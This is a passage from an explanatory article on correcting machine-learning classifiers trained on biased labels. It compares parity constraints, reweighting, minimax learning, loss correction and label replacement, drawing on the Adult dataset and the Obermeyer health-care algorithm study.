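The paper's tests on people's records do not show whether the method recovers the true labels, because its accuracy is measured against the recorded ones. On the Adult dataset, aiming for parity reduced the gap between a group's rate of positive predictions and the overall rate from 0.117 to 0.004, and raised the error rate from 14.2% to 16.5%. This would be a success if men and women earned high incomes equally often, but nothing in the income records suggests that they did.

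Other methods change the labels themselves. According to *GFLC*, Fair-OBNC corrects suspect labels in a way that brings the training data closer to parity. Like reweighting, this makes the labels worse if the gap is real. *Bias-Tolerant Fair Classification* (2021) instead uses a loss designed to tolerate label bias. In its experiments, some standard fairness methods reached a given level of fairness by moving decisions away from the true labels.

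### Choosing for the worst case

A firm that does not know how biased its labels are can look for a predictor that does tolerably well whatever the level of bias. Heng-Chien Liou's *Fair Learning with Biased Labels*, a poster at the ICML machine learning conference in July 2026, takes this approach. It uses a minimax criterion, which selects the available predictor whose largest possible error on the unbiased data is smallest.

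Selecting all of B's strong files leads to no mistakes in the first of the two worlds and 300 in the second, while rejecting them all leads to 500 and 200. A cautious firm would select them all, because its worst case would then be 300 mistakes rather than 500. If it could also select half of them at random, it would expect 250 mistakes in either world.

The choice depends on how many of the 500 the firm thinks could be qualified. If it were sure that no more than 250 were, rejecting them all would cause at most 250 mistakes, while selecting them all could still cause 300. Evidence that limits how biased the labels could be is therefore useful even if it does not give the flip rate.

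*Fair Learning with Biased Labels* shows that solving the minimax problem is equivalent to minimising a corrected risk, which is the error on the observed labels minus a correction. The correction has an explicit formula, so software can solve the problem using only the biased data. Loss correction has a similar structure. In the first world, a rule that selects B's strong files disagrees with 300 ratings. The managers caused all 300 disagreements, so subtracting them leaves the true error of zero.

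On semi-synthetic datasets, which combine real and simulated data, the new methods were fairer and more accurate than unconstrained training when evaluated on the unbiased distribution. This does not establish an advantage over parity or reweighting, since unconstrained training is easier to beat when labels are heavily biased.

### Replacing the label

Sometimes the best repair is to predict something else, as with the American health-care software described earlier, which used the cost of patients' care to represent how much care they needed.

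*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared Black and white patients with the same risk score and found more signs of uncontrolled illness among the Black patients. Correcting this disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers took their results to the software's manufacturer. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a new target. Combining predicted costs with the predicted number of active chronic conditions for each patient reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

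Enforcing parity could have made matters worse. Black patients received 17.7% of the places under the original software, when their health needs justified 46.5%. Black people make up about 14% of the US population, so if the patients had a similar mix, equal selection rates would have reduced their share to about 14%.

Replacing the label requires a record that is closer to the true target. Obermeyer and colleagues could use medical records to check the cost-based scores, but a firm that has only managers' ratings has no such alternative. The new label may also have errors. If Black patients see doctors less often, for example, some of their chronic conditions may go undiagnosed, and a count of recorded conditions would still understate their needs.

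### When parity is the better choice

The table compares three repairs in variations of the examples with strong and weak files and with graded scores. The row with missing people uses Blum and Stangl's example with equal groups and a flip rate of 55%, and measures parity among all applicants. In the last row, B's labels are correct, but the managers rate 60% of A's unqualified people suitable.

| | No repair | Parity | Reweighting B's positives | Loss correction |
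|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What the firm must know** | Nothing | The right selection rates are equal | True shares are equal and only B's data are biased, in one way | The flip rates in each group |
| Equal groups, B's flip rate 0.6 | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Same data, but the labels are right | 90% | 85% | 85% | 90% |
| B is 90% of applicants, flip rate 0.6 | 55% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Scores from 0 to 1, flip rate 0.6 | 62.5% | 70.4% | 75% | 75% |
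| B's labels flipped and people missing | 87.5% | 100% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Errors in A's labels instead | 75% | 100% | 75% | 100% |

Loss correction is best or tied for best in every row of the table, but only because it uses the correct flip rates. If the firm has a good estimate of those rates, from a work test or a matched experiment, it has little reason to use parity to improve accuracy.

Parity is most useful when the firm has good evidence that the right selection rates are equal but does not know how the labels went wrong. In the last row, the software without a repair selects everyone in A, because most of A's unqualified people are rated suitable. Raising the weight of B's positives does not change that. Parity does, even if the firm does not know which group's labels are wrong. Under parity, selecting A's unqualified people would also mean selecting B's, who are correctly rated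 unsuitable, and the added errors lead the software to select only the qualified half of each group.

If it is known that only B's labels are wrong and that nobody is missing from the data, reweighting is safer. Reweighting uses the same assumption about the true gap, doesn't change decisions about A, and still works when B makes up most of the population.
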